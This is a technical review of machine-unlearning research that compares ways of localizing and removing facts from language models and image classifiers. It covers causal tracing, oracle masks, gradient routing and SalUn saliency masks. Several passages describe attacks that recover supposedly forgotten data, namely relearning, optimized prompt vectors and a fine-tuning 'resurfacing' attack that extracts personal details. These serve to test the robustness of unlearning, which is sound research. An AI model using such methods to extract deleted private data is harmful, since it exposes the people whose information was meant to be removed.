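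### What the probes and weight masks add

Guo and colleagues also checked whether the original sport was still readable inside the edited models. They trained probes on athletes whose sports they hadn't changed, then applied the probes to the edited athletes. After output-tracing edits, the probes recovered the original sport from early layers with close to 100% accuracy. After lookup edits, the probes recovered the original sport least accurately and began to predict the new sport at an earlier layer.

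Part of this difference follows from the architecture. Training a layer can't affect the activations in the layers before it, so an edit confined to later components leaves the early layers unchanged. The result shows that the information is still there after such edits, but not whether later components can still use it. In Gemma-2-9B, the probes also gave similar results for the whole model, all MLP blocks and random MLP blocks, so the advantage there was mostly over output tracing.

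The weight-mask experiments control for the size of the change. Guo and colleagues trained a mask that sets some weights to zero, with a penalty that keeps the number small, instead of adjusting the weights. Masks confined to output-tracing components needed to remove far fewer weights to stop the model from giving the basketball answers when the questions used the trained wording. But at every mask size tested, the unlearning carried over to multiple-choice questions only when the mask was in the lookup layers. An earlier workshop version, *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, also found that automated localizations needed smaller edits but gave much less robust unlearning.

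Guo and colleagues also used the masks to see which mechanism each method changed, with about 6 million weights masked in each case. Attribution patching masked 0.60% of the weights in the extraction heads, five times the share it masked in the lookup weights (0.12%). Causal tracing masked 0.11% of the weights in the extraction heads, 0.15% in the extraction MLP blocks and 0.13% in the lookup blocks. They take both results as support for their account, but the causal-tracing figures are too close together to give it much support.

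### Relearning and tuning

Guo and colleagues tested relearning on athletes whose sports they had changed in the models. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited in the components chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the original answers, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers.

That contrast is weaker evidence for localization than it seems. In the appendix, Guo and colleagues describe the whole model, all MLP blocks, random components and random MLP blocks as "competitive" with the lookup layers on this test. If random MLP blocks do nearly as well, the main finding is that the components picked by output tracing are unusually bad places to train. Relearning didn't distinguish the methods on the other tasks. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7% of the original answers.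 After a whole-sport edit, every model recovered everything, because training on half the basketball players is enough to teach a model the answer for the rest.

Guo and colleagues also attacked the models through the prompt, with similar results. They optimized extra input vectors to recover the correct sports for half the athletes, then tested them on the other half. In Gemma-2-9B, the attack recovered over 60% of the answers from models edited by output tracing, but under 40% from models trained in the lookup layers, in all MLP blocks or throughout. It recovered little in most other settings.

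Learning-rate tuning may also have favoured some methods. Guo and colleagues tried six learning rates only for the lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model. They reused the causal tracing rate for random components and attribution patching, the lookup-layer rate for random MLP blocks, and the whole-model rate for all MLP blocks. But the best rate varied a lot, and for 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B it was ten times higher for the lookup layers than for the whole model. Reusing rates may therefore have weakened the random and all-MLP baselines.

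They did choose the rates without looking at multiple-choice accuracy, so they weren't tuning directly for the main result. But several rates were nearly tied on their criteria and might have given different multiple-choice results. For the basketball table, Guo and colleagues used the same rate for every method, which avoids borrowing but may suit some methods better than others.

### Would training early MLP blocks do as well?

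An engineer relying only on Geva and colleagues might skip localization and train the MLP blocks in the first quarter of the model. In Gemma-7B, those are nearly the same blocks that the probes selected. Guo and colleagues compared the lookup layers with random MLP blocks and with all MLP blocks, but not with a contiguous run of early ones. Their sports results could therefore support a simple rule about depth just as well as a procedure for finding where a model looks up particular facts.

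Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, came close to testing that rule. They had to remove fictional personal details and other documents that a competition's organizers had trained into OLMo models. Causal tracing picked out layers 0–5, further evidence that output tracing can find early layers. They then trained different parts of the 7B model for the same number of passes through the data. The table shows accuracy in percent on questions about the forgotten and retained documents, and on MMLU, where the original model scored about 51%.

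| Components trained | Forgotten documents | Retained documents | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.0 | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| Layers 0–5, attention and MLP | 14.7 | 94.6 | 41.0 |
| Layers 0–5, MLP only | 29.2 | 83.9 | 47.7 |
| Layers 0–5, attention only | 61.4 | 95.8 | 47.2 |

Restricting training to the early layers preserved much more of the material the model was meant to keep, and training their MLP blocks removed more than training their attention blocks. But Agrawal and Huang didn't train any other group of six layers, so the benefit may come from training fewer layers rather than from training early ones. Training only the early layers also didn't reliably protect general knowledge. In their final submission, which used a larger dataset, the 7B model's MMLU score fell to 27.5%, close to guessing.

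Another entry in the same competition, *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It found that middle layers gave the best balance between forgetting and general ability, but it preferred later layers overall because they better resisted attacks that infer whether a text was in the training data. Hiding that a text was in the training data is a different goal from preventing a model from using a fact in a new format, so the best layers for each may differ.

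Other direct comparisons also count against a general rule that early layers are best. *ZeroUnlearn* found that general abilities suffered badly when it edited the early layers where its trace peaked, so it edited middle layers instead. In *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), training only layers 1–4 of Llama-3.2-1B reduced one measure of remaining knowledge from 5.80 to 4.80 and lowered a utility score from 2.90 to 2.05. Training a single late layer reduced the knowledge measure to 2.35 and left utility at 2.85. However, good results on such measures don't show that the fact would stay hidden in another format or after relearning.

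Some studies vary only the layer at which they apply an extra loss. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) got worse results with earlier layers. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that middle and late layers gave better resistance to relearning. These results are less direct evidence about which weights to train, because a loss measured at a late layer can still change weights in earlier ones.

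There is also evidence that unlearning can target layers that are too late in the model. When the intervention in *PrivUn* (2026) began only at layer 24, private information survived in earlier layers and attacks recovered it about 48–49% of the time. In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), the last layers had large gradients, but training only the last two gave poor unlearning. Choosing the layers with the largest gradients could therefore lead to the same mistake that Guo and colleagues attribute to output tracing. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) studied unlearned models that gave the original answer again when an attacker added an optimized string of text. The attention heads still carrying that answer were mostly in later layers, as one would expect if unlearning had left lookup intact.

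*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) does favour early layers. It tested six layers of a small Gemma model, and intervening at layer 3 lowered accuracy on hazardous cyber-security questions the most. But it chose the layer by that drop alone, and a larger drop could also reflect broader damage to the model.

Which early components to train may also depend on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing in 17 models. GPT and Llama models relied on early MLP blocks, as expected, but early attention contributed more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. This difference appeared when they zeroed whole blocks, but not in a weaker ablation. Guo and colleagues tested only Gemma and Llama models, so training early MLP blocks might miss much of the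 lookup in Qwen.

Among the later experiments, *Where Identity Lives* (2026) came closest to a full set of controls. It used causal tracing to rank the MLP blocks in a model that handles images and text, then trained the top-ranked blocks to make the model forget particular people. Only training these blocks produced substantial forgetting while preserving the model's other knowledge well. Training middle-ranked blocks produced too little forgetting, while training random or bottom-ranked blocks produced forgetting only as the model lost what it should have kept. Attention also had a strong tracing peak, but training it barely reduced what the model remembered about those people. This fits the distinction between supplying and delivering a fact. The success of the top-ranked MLP blocks suggests that output tracing can work when the experimenter first restricts it to the right type of component.

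Training the right type of component can still leave the information in the model. In a small controlled model, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited different components to remove a secret, then trained the model on that secret again. The secret came back after three steps when the edit was in an MLP block, compared with two steps for the unedited model. This test is harsher than retraining on other facts, because the retraining data contain the answer. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) describes hundreds of small experiments in which relearning usually undid unlearning immediately. Changes to the training procedure helped, such as including an adversary that relearns the unwanted material during unlearning.

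Nobody knows exactly which weights store such facts in an ordinary pretrained model, so a localized method that fails may have targeted the wrong weights. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to address this.

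## Unlearning when the storage location is known

Experimenters can be sure where a model stores information if they choose the location themselves. They train the model on new information while freezing all but a chosen set of weights, so whatever it learns has to go into that set. A list of those weights, called an oracle mask, gives an unlearning method perfect localization. If unlearning inside the mask still works no better than unlearning elsewhere, inaccurate localization can't be the reason.

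Lee and colleagues ran this comparison and found no difference. The following year, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) concluded in *LACUNA* that targeting the weights that store the knowledge makes unlearning more thorough and harder to reverse. But the two studies measured different outcomes, and only Lee and colleagues included a random control.

### Planting facts to test the localization methods

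Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, had already planted facts for a different purpose, which was to see whether localization methods could find them. They planted them in value vectors. The second weight matrix of an MLP block consists of thousands of vectors $v_i$, and the block's output is a weighted sum of them,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i.$$

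The activation $m_i(x)$ of neuron $i$ sets how much of $v_i$ goes into the sum. On a common view, each value vector stores a piece of information and its neuron controls when the model retrieves it.

Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences about facts that became known after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they made a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of the value vectors at random, and trained only those until the copy had memorized the sentence. Then they counted how many of the trained vectors each method found.

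A second test used texts that the models had memorized in their ordinary training. Nobody knows where the models store these texts, so Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that a method picked for one text and measured how far accuracy fell on that text and on other memorized texts. The table shows both tests for Pythia-6.9B, with facts planted in 0.1% of the vectors and 0.5% of neurons switched off.

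| Method | Planted vectors found (%) | Accuracy lost on the target text (points) | Accuracy lost on other texts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 46.4 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.5 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 34.0 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Hard Concrete and Slimming come from research on shrinking networks. Both learn a mask over all the neurons at once to find a small set that can reproduce the text. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. Activations, the simplest method, multiplies the size of $m_i$ by the length of $v_i$ and averages over the text. It ranked last overall but still found planted vectors far more often than chance.

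No method isolated a single text. Switching off the neurons behind one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another. Chang and colleagues left open whether the methods were imprecise or the model really does use the same neurons for related texts. The memories were also spread over many layers. In GPT-2 XL, switching off a few neurons in each of 47 layers erased a text much more effectively than switching off the same total number in one layer. (The bottom layer was an exception, but removing neurons there damaged everything.)

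Chang and colleagues switched neurons off instead of retraining them because switching off allows so little freedom that it can only succeed on the right neurons. They warned that gradient training, which most unlearning methods use, might succeed even with poor localization.

### Random value vectors against three localization methods

Before planting anything, Lee and colleagues checked whether existing localization methods help unlearning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on all of TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, then tried to make the models forget 10% of the data and keep the rest. Each localization method ranked the value vectors, and only the top 10% could change during unlearning. The control was a random 10% of the vectors, drawn three times.

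The three methods were Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE. MemFlex and WAGLE are unlearning methods that use gradients, as does some work on image models. MemFlex picks places where the gradient on the material to forget is large and points in a different direction from the gradient on the material to keep. WAGLE scores each weight by its estimated contribution to forgetting, minus a penalty for interfering with retention.

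Comparing these methods at one arbitrary moment would be unfair, because one might have forgotten more and another retained more. Lee and colleagues therefore used two measures of the trade-off. The first builds on extraction strength. If $k$ is the smallest number of answer tokens that the model must see before it can complete the answer correctly, and the answer has $|y|$ tokens, then

$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}.$$

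A model that needs three tokens of a ten-token answer scores 0.7. Good unlearning lowers this score for the forgotten answers and keeps it high for the others. To see the whole trade-off, Lee and colleagues blended the original weights $\theta_o$ with the unlearned weights $\theta_u$,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta_u,$$

raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. At each step they plotted forgetting (one minus the score on the forgotten answers) against retention. AUES is the area under that curve.

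The other measure, MU95, is the forget quality at the blend where the model's general utility on TOFU has fallen to 95% of its original value. Forget quality reflects how closely the model resembles one that was never trained on the forgotten authors. Higher is better for both measures, and MU95 is negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Vectors trained | Llama AUES | Llama MU95 | OLMo AUES | OLMo MU95 |
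|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors did best in every case, although in Llama their AUES lead over WAGLE was smaller than the variation between random draws. One likely reason is that a vector with a high score tends to matter for many things at once, as Chang and colleagues had found, so changing it does more collateral damage. The learning rates fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues set the rate so that the model forgot almost everything in each run, and the random vectors needed a rate six times higher than the ones chosen by Activations or WAGLE. The selected vectors seem to have influenced the output more, but not in a way specific to the forgotten authors.

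Different learning rates could also have distorted the comparison, but WAGLE still had a worse MU95 than the random control in two follow-ups with Llama where both used the same rate. The first follow-up trained only 5% of the vectors (−16.82 for WAGLE against −14.34 for the control). The second restored WAGLE's original procedure, which scores individual weights and trains the top 80% of them (−13.54 against −11.40). AUES was nearly tied in both. The second follow-up also partly answers the objection that WAGLE and MemFlex were not designed to rank value vectors. Lee and colleagues made no such check for MemFlex, which normally chooses among whole modules. They also didn't train the full model for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether restricting the update was worthwhile.

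### Unlearning inside and outside the planted location

To rule out poor localization as the cause, Lee and colleagues then planted the knowledge themselves:

1. They trained all the weights of a model on the 90% of TOFU that it should keep. The result never saw the forgotten authors, so it is what perfect unlearning would produce.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the remaining authors.
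3. They made the model unlearn those authors by training either the same vectors (oracle) or an equally large random set with no overlap (random).

They repeated this for four unlearning objectives, with five random seeds each. WGA lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, giving more weight to tokens the model is confident about. NPO treats those answers as negative examples and measures progress relative to the original model. DPO trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". RMU scrambles the model's internal activations. Within each pair, the oracle and random runs used the same objective and learning rate, so only the location differed.

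| Model and objective | AUES, random | AUES, oracle | MU95, random | MU95, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | −10.33 | −10.00 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | −9.45 | −8.56 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | −13.26 | −13.60 |
| Llama, RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | −13.75 | −13.64 |
| OLMo, WGA | 0.609 | 0.605 | −13.88 | −13.77 |
| OLMo, NPO | 0.638 | 0.639 | −14.19 | −14.33 |
| OLMo, DPO | 0.561 | 0.568 | −13.62 | −13.52 |
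| OLMo, RMU | 0.437 | 0.439 | −12.95 | −13.62 |

The oracle won 9 of the 16 comparisons, about what chance would give, and every p-value was above 0.3. High p-values from five seeds don't prove that location has no effect. MU95 for NPO in Llama had a standard deviation of almost 2 across the random runs, which could easily hide a moderate benefit. AUES varied less, and the oracle never led by more than 0.007 on that metric. On LUME, a dataset of invented personal records, the oracle averaged 0.482 and random vectors averaged 0.473, again with no significant difference.

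The design works against the oracle because the first step trained every weight on facts about the authors to be kept, including the vectors that later received the planted knowledge. The oracle's 10% therefore held as much retained knowledge as any other 10%, and training it put just as much of that knowledge at risk. The same is probably true of real models, since nothing in their training separates sensitive facts from the rest.

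### How the wrong weights can remove a fact

The formula for an MLP block suggests how this is possible. Suppose planting changed each vector $v_i$ in the target set $T$ by $\delta_i$. Training a different set $R$ can cancel the effect if it finds changes $\varepsilon_j$ such that

$$\sum_{j \in R} m_j(x)\,\varepsilon_j \approx -\sum_{i \in T} m_i(x)\,\delta_i$$

for the prompts about the forgotten authors. There are only 400 such questions, and 10% of the value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B comes to roughly 1,400 per layer, so there should be many solutions.

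Lee and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained each MLP block's output to match that of a clean model, which had never seen the forgotten authors, instead of training on the model's answers. This training signal no longer left the choice of internal solution open, so if the planted location mattered, the effect should have appeared here. Yet random vectors reproduced the clean model's outputs about as well as the target vectors did. Hase and colleagues had suggested something similar for fact editing, where one layer can override what others contribute.

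However, unlearning can cancel a fact without deleting it. In the random runs the planted vectors were frozen, so the weights that encoded the forgotten authors didn't change. The cancellation also depends on the activations $m_j(x)$, which could shift when someone asks in a new format or trains the model further. Guo and colleagues, for example, saw the benefit of targeting the lookup layers mostly when the answer format changed. Lee and colleagues didn't run a relearning test, and their measures may not distinguish cancelling from deleting. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that reversible and irreversible forgetting give similar results on measures based on the model's output tokens.

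### Planted personal data and the resurfacing attack

Boglioni and colleagues did test whether forgotten information comes back. They planted the details of 1,200 invented people in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the weights, scattered at random through most of the model. During further pretraining, text about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. They assigned three groups to be forgotten and three to be kept, so the two kinds of information were stored in different weights.

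They then ran four unlearning methods on four types of detail: email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licences.

- SimNPO, a variant of NPO, can change the whole model. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) ranked it best of eight unlearning methods, while cautioning about how it made the ranking.
- AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits MLP blocks in a few early-to-middle layers. Boglioni and colleagues took the layers from earlier work and did not run causal tracing.
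- MemFlex chooses modules by their gradients.
- OracleGrad, their own method, raises the loss on what to forget and lowers it on what to keep, changing only the weights in the forget groups' masks.

To measure localization precision, they scored each weight by how much it changed and computed the ROC AUC. The AUC is the probability that a random weight inside the mask scores higher than a random weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several scores, including one for whether unlearning reversed the change made by planting, and reported each method's best result. For email addresses in the 1B model, SimNPO reached 0.515 and OracleGrad 0.915.

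The oracle's score follows from its design, since it can only change weights inside the mask. The other methods had little chance of scoring well, because they pick whole layers or modules while the mask is scattered weight by weight. AlphaEdit and MemFlex did no better when Boglioni and colleagues looked only inside the components those methods edited. The low scores confirm that these methods don't find the storage weights, but they don't show how the methods would do on knowledge that is less scattered.

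Low precision didn't prevent forgetting. The table shows the percentage of answer tokens the 1B model still predicted correctly after each unlearning method.

| Information to forget | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | OracleGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 63.2 | 36.8 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| Phone numbers | 39.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Birth cities | 56.6 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Driver's licences | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

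In the resurfacing attack, Boglioni and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people. The model had memorized these people's details, which were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then prompted the model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once. The fine-tuning trained only small matrices added to the last two layers, which had held none of the planted data, so the attack tests whether those layers can learn to read out information that earlier layers still supply.

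For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the profiles, SimNPO leaked fewer and OracleGrad the fewest. For the numerical details, phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted leakage as well as OracleGrad did. In one odd exception, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked largely the same profiles, and in one comparison of driver's licences the profiles were identical. Boglioni and colleagues took this as a sign that some profiles are hard to forget, whatever the method.

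### Does the oracle's robustness come from its location?

Boglioni and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that precise targeting leads to real erasure. But precision can't explain why the results differ across types of information. In the 7B model, for instance, SimNPO's precision stayed at about 0.51 to 0.52 and OracleGrad's at about 0.91 for all four types, yet OracleGrad's advantage under attack disappeared for the numerical ones.

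How much each method had forgotten before the attack may explain more of the difference in robustness. In the 1B model, SimNPO still predicted 17.7% of email tokens, against 1.6% for OracleGrad, so more information remained for the attack to extract. On phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO predicted less than 2% and was as robust as OracleGrad. This can't be the whole explanation, because MemFlex had also reduced driver's licences and birth cities to 0.0% without becoming especially robust. Still, a fair test of robustness would compare methods that had forgotten the same amount.

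The more basic problem is that OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective as well as its mask. Boglioni and colleagues tuned the two separately, and in the 7B model SimNPO's learning rate was twice OracleGrad's. They don't report running OracleGrad's objective on a random mask of the same size, or on the whole model. Without those runs, we can't tell whether its success comes from the location, from changing only about 15% of the maskable weights, or from the objective.

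The side effects suggest that restricting the update matters a good deal, whichever weights it is restricted to. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 points, depending on the information removed. The three restricted methods never lowered it by more than 1.5 points, and two of them had a precision of exactly 0.500. When removing driver's licences, MemFlex forgot as thoroughly as OracleGrad and did not lower MMLU accuracy. It did worse on the profiles it was supposed to keep, where it still ranked the correct tokens first but gave the right answer an average probability of 9.2%, compared with 99.8% for OracleGrad. OracleGrad may owe some of that advantage to the separate masks, which stopped it from changing the weights that held those profiles, a protection that Lee and colleagues' oracle lacked.

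The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In both, training the wrong weights can work about as well as training the right ones for immediate forgetting. Lee and colleagues have the better evidence on whether targeting the right location improves the balance between forgetting and retention, because they changed only the location. They found no sign that it does. Whether it makes forgetting harder to reverse remains open. There is good reason to expect that it would, since training elsewhere leaves the planted weights intact, but *LACUNA* doesn't isolate the effect. Running the resurfacing attack on Lee and colleagues' oracle and random models would test this directly.

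The difference in scale between the masks may matter too. Lee and colleagues planted knowledge in whole value vectors in the MLP blocks, while Boglioni and colleagues scattered it over single weights in both attention and MLP blocks. One set of value vectors may be able to replace another more easily than one set of scattered weights can, though neither paper tested this.

### Creating a location during training

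The technique behind *LACUNA*'s masks also suggests a practical use. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, decides during training which weights may learn from which data. For a text belonging to group $g$, the gradient for each weight $\theta_i$ becomes

$$m_i^{(g)} \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $m_i^{(g)}$ is 1 for that group's weights and 0 for all others. A developer who expects to delete something later can use this to decide in advance where the model will store it, and then needs no localization method at all. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that this may be the better course for sensitive data, since ordinary training may not store memories in any compact place.

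The restriction makes learning harder. With masks covering 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorized the personal details well enough to be useful for testing. At 5% both did, though less well than models trained without masks. Scores on most benchmarks of general ability stayed close to those of the original models.

Routing also requires the developer to recognize sensitive text before training on it, so it can't be applied to models that already exist. It can separate only as many groups as there are masks, and Boglioni and colleagues' implementation allows up to 32 because it stores one bit per mask in a 32-bit number for each weight. With 1,200 people in six groups, about 200 people share each mask. Deleting one person would mean changing weights that also store information about the others in the group. The experiments didn't test this, because each group was meant to be either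 forgotten or kept as a whole.

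## Unlearning image classes with gradient-chosen weights

After an image classifier has been trained, gradient routing is no longer an option, and a popular alternative is to use gradients to choose which weights to change. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known method of this kind, saliency unlearning, based on the idea that unlearning works better when it concentrates on the weights that matter most for the data to be forgotten. Later methods such as *WSS-CL* (2025) still use a mask to select weights in this way.

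SalUn takes the original model's loss $\ell_f$ on the images to forget and computes its gradient for every weight $\theta_i$. The mask is

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\partial \ell_f / \partial \theta_i\right| \ge \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Fan and colleagues usually set the threshold $\gamma$ at the median, so half the weights can change. They then train the model to give random wrong labels to the images it should forget and correct labels to the rest, updating only the weights where $m_i = 1$.

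Suppose four weights have gradients of 0.02, −0.90, 0.10 and −0.40 on the images to forget. The median of their absolute values is 0.25, so the mask is (0, 1, 0, 1) and only the second and fourth weights can change. SalUn computes the mask once, before training starts, so the first weight stays frozen even if the wrong labels later give it a large gradient.

### The original evidence for the mask

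Fan and colleagues tested SalUn mainly on ResNet-18, a small convolutional image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small photos in ten classes. In the main experiment, the model had to forget a random 10% of its training images. They measured how far each method ended up from the ideal result, a model retrained from scratch without those images. The gap in the table is the average difference from the retrained model, in percentage points, across four measures: accuracy on forgotten, retained and test images, and the score of a membership inference attack, which predicts whether an image was in the training data.

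| Unlearning method | Gap without mask | Gap with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels (SalUn when masked) | 7.15 | 1.15 |
| Further training on retained images | 3.78 | 2.37 |
| Influence functions | 4.06 | 3.57 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.12 | 4.06 |

The mask helped random labelling a lot but barely helped gradient ascent. Almost all of the gain for random labelling came from the membership inference score, which fell from 37.4 to 14.4, close to the retrained model's 12.9. The mask didn't make unlearning faster (2.66 minutes with it and 2.64 without).

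But any mask of that size might have produced the same gain. For classifiers, Fan and colleagues compared the saliency mask only with no mask. They showed a random mask only for an image generator, and only through sample pictures. With the random mask, the generator produced noise when asked for airplanes, the forgotten class, and poorer pictures of several other classes.

### Replacing the saliency mask with a random one

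Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, ran the missing comparison for classifiers. They made ResNet-18 forget one class at a time, using SalUn's mask, a random mask of the same size, or no mask. Everything else was the same, including the starting model, training objective, learning rate and ten passes through the data. They did this for all ten CIFAR-10 classes and for ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with finer categories, with three random seeds each.

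All three arms reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. To see whether the class survived inside the model, Habbati and colleagues used three main measures:

- A linear probe, trained on labelled examples of every class, tests whether the forgotten class is still readable from the features that feed the model's final classifier.
- Prototype recovery averages the features of five images from the forgotten class and checks how often other images of that class lie closer to this average than to those of the other classes.
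- Layer-wise CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares the activations of the original and unlearned models, layer by layer, to show where unlearning changed them.

The table gives prototype recovery in percent. Higher values mean that the class is easier to recover.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Unlearned, saliency mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Unlearned, random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
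| Unlearned, no mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained | 25.5 | 22.4 |

Habbati and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether the arms differed by less than 5 percentage points, a margin they fixed in advance. On CIFAR-10, every pair of arms was equivalent within that margin (p < 0.001). On CIFAR-100, the test was inconclusive because prototype recovery varied too much between classes, and they estimated that they would have needed about 40 classes. Linear-probe results were equivalent on both datasets, with differences of at most 0.6 points. The CKA profiles were also nearly identical, with little change until the last of the network's four blocks. Saliency had no consistent advantage when they varied the mask size from 10% to 70% of the weights, though they tried this on only three classes per dataset.

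So choosing weights by saliency gave no measurable benefit here. The CIFAR-10 result is less informative than it appears from its p-values, though, because unlearning had barely moved prototype recovery from the original 94.3% in any arm. If the training objective leaves a class's features almost untouched, the choice of weights can't make much difference to them. The linear probe also left little room for a better mask to improve the result, since even the retrained model, which had never seen the class, scored 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 98.0% and 92.5% for SalUn.

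The labels may help explain why the features survived. Habbati and colleagues describe the wrong labels as random, but after unlearning, most images in each CIFAR-10 class were classified as the next class in the official list (airplanes became automobiles, automobiles became birds, and trucks, the last class, became airplanes). The six CIFAR-100 classes on which all three arms agreed follow the same pattern (apples became aquarium fish, the next class alphabetically). Habbati and colleagues attribute the agreement between arms to the geometry of the model's features, but a simpler explanation is that their code gave every forgotten image the next label in the list. A model can satisfy that objective by renaming the class while keeping its images grouped together, whereas random labels might break up the group. The comparison between masks would still be fair, since all three arms seem to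 have used the same labels, but its result might not carry over to SalUn's original objective.

### Gradient concentration

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equal results mainly to the gradient being concentrated in the network's last layers. Before they applied any mask, the last two blocks and the final classifier held about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100.

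To see why this could make the choice of mask nearly irrelevant, consider one small training step with learning rate $\eta$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the training loss for weight $i$, the masked step lowers that loss by roughly

$$\eta \sum_i m_i\, g_i^2 .$$

Suppose the squared gradients add up to 92 in the late layers and 8 in the early ones. A random mask that keeps half the weights would retain about 46 and 4. A saliency mask, which keeps the weights with the largest gradients, might retain 90 and 7.8. With either mask, about 92% of the effect comes from the late layers. The saliency mask makes faster progress per step, but the random mask has plenty of time to catch up over ten passes through the data. The late layers also contain millions of weights, so changing a random half of them is probably enough to relabel one class. Lee and colleagues' results suggest the same for language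 models, where masks from WAGLE and MemFlex did no better than random ones.

However, the late layers hold most of the gradient largely because they hold most of the weights. The same two blocks and classifier contain about 94% of ResNet-18's weights, calculated from the mask sizes that Habbati and colleagues report. The average squared gradient per weight is therefore no larger in the late layers than in the early ones, and on CIFAR-100 it is smaller. A random mask would also fall mostly in the late layers. The pattern isn't specific to forgetting either, since gradients on the retained images were about as concentrated (95% and 79%).

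Habbati and colleagues tested their explanation by freezing the last block and the classifier, which left 24.8% of the weights free to change. If forgetting had to go through the late layers, this should have prevented it, but accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. They acknowledge that this disproves part of their account. The linear probe still identified the class about as well as after SalUn. But on CIFAR-100, prototype recovery was 59.0%, compared with 25.5% for SalUn, so the choice of which blocks can change does affect that measure. The choice of which half of the weights could change made no detectable difference when both masks were spread across the whole network.

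A more direct test would equalize the gradients. Before choosing a mask and at every training step, one could divide each block's gradient by its length,

$$\hat g_b = \frac{g_b}{\lVert g_b \rVert},$$

so that every block has the same total squared gradient. A saliency mask would then favour the early blocks, whose fewer weights would have larger rescaled gradients, while a random mask would still take half of every block. If concentration explains the original tie, the two masks should now give different results. If they still tie, a better explanation would be that many different sets of weights can do the job. A rougher version would replace the plain gradient descent used in these experiments with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by its recent gradients. Adam is also common in language-model training, so gradient concentration may matter less there.

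### How specific are the masks?

Habbati and colleagues also argue that saliency masks select much the same weights whichever class the model is to forget. They measured the overlap between two masks with the Jaccard index $J$, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. Two unrelated masks that each cover half the weights have $J = 1/3$ on average. Masks for different classes had $J = 0.397$ on CIFAR-10 and 0.405 on CIFAR-100. From these they computed a specificity index,

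$$\frac{J - 1/3}{1 - 1/3},$$

which came to 0.096 and 0.107, with a range of 0.09 to 0.11 across seeds. They interpret these low values as weak class specificity.

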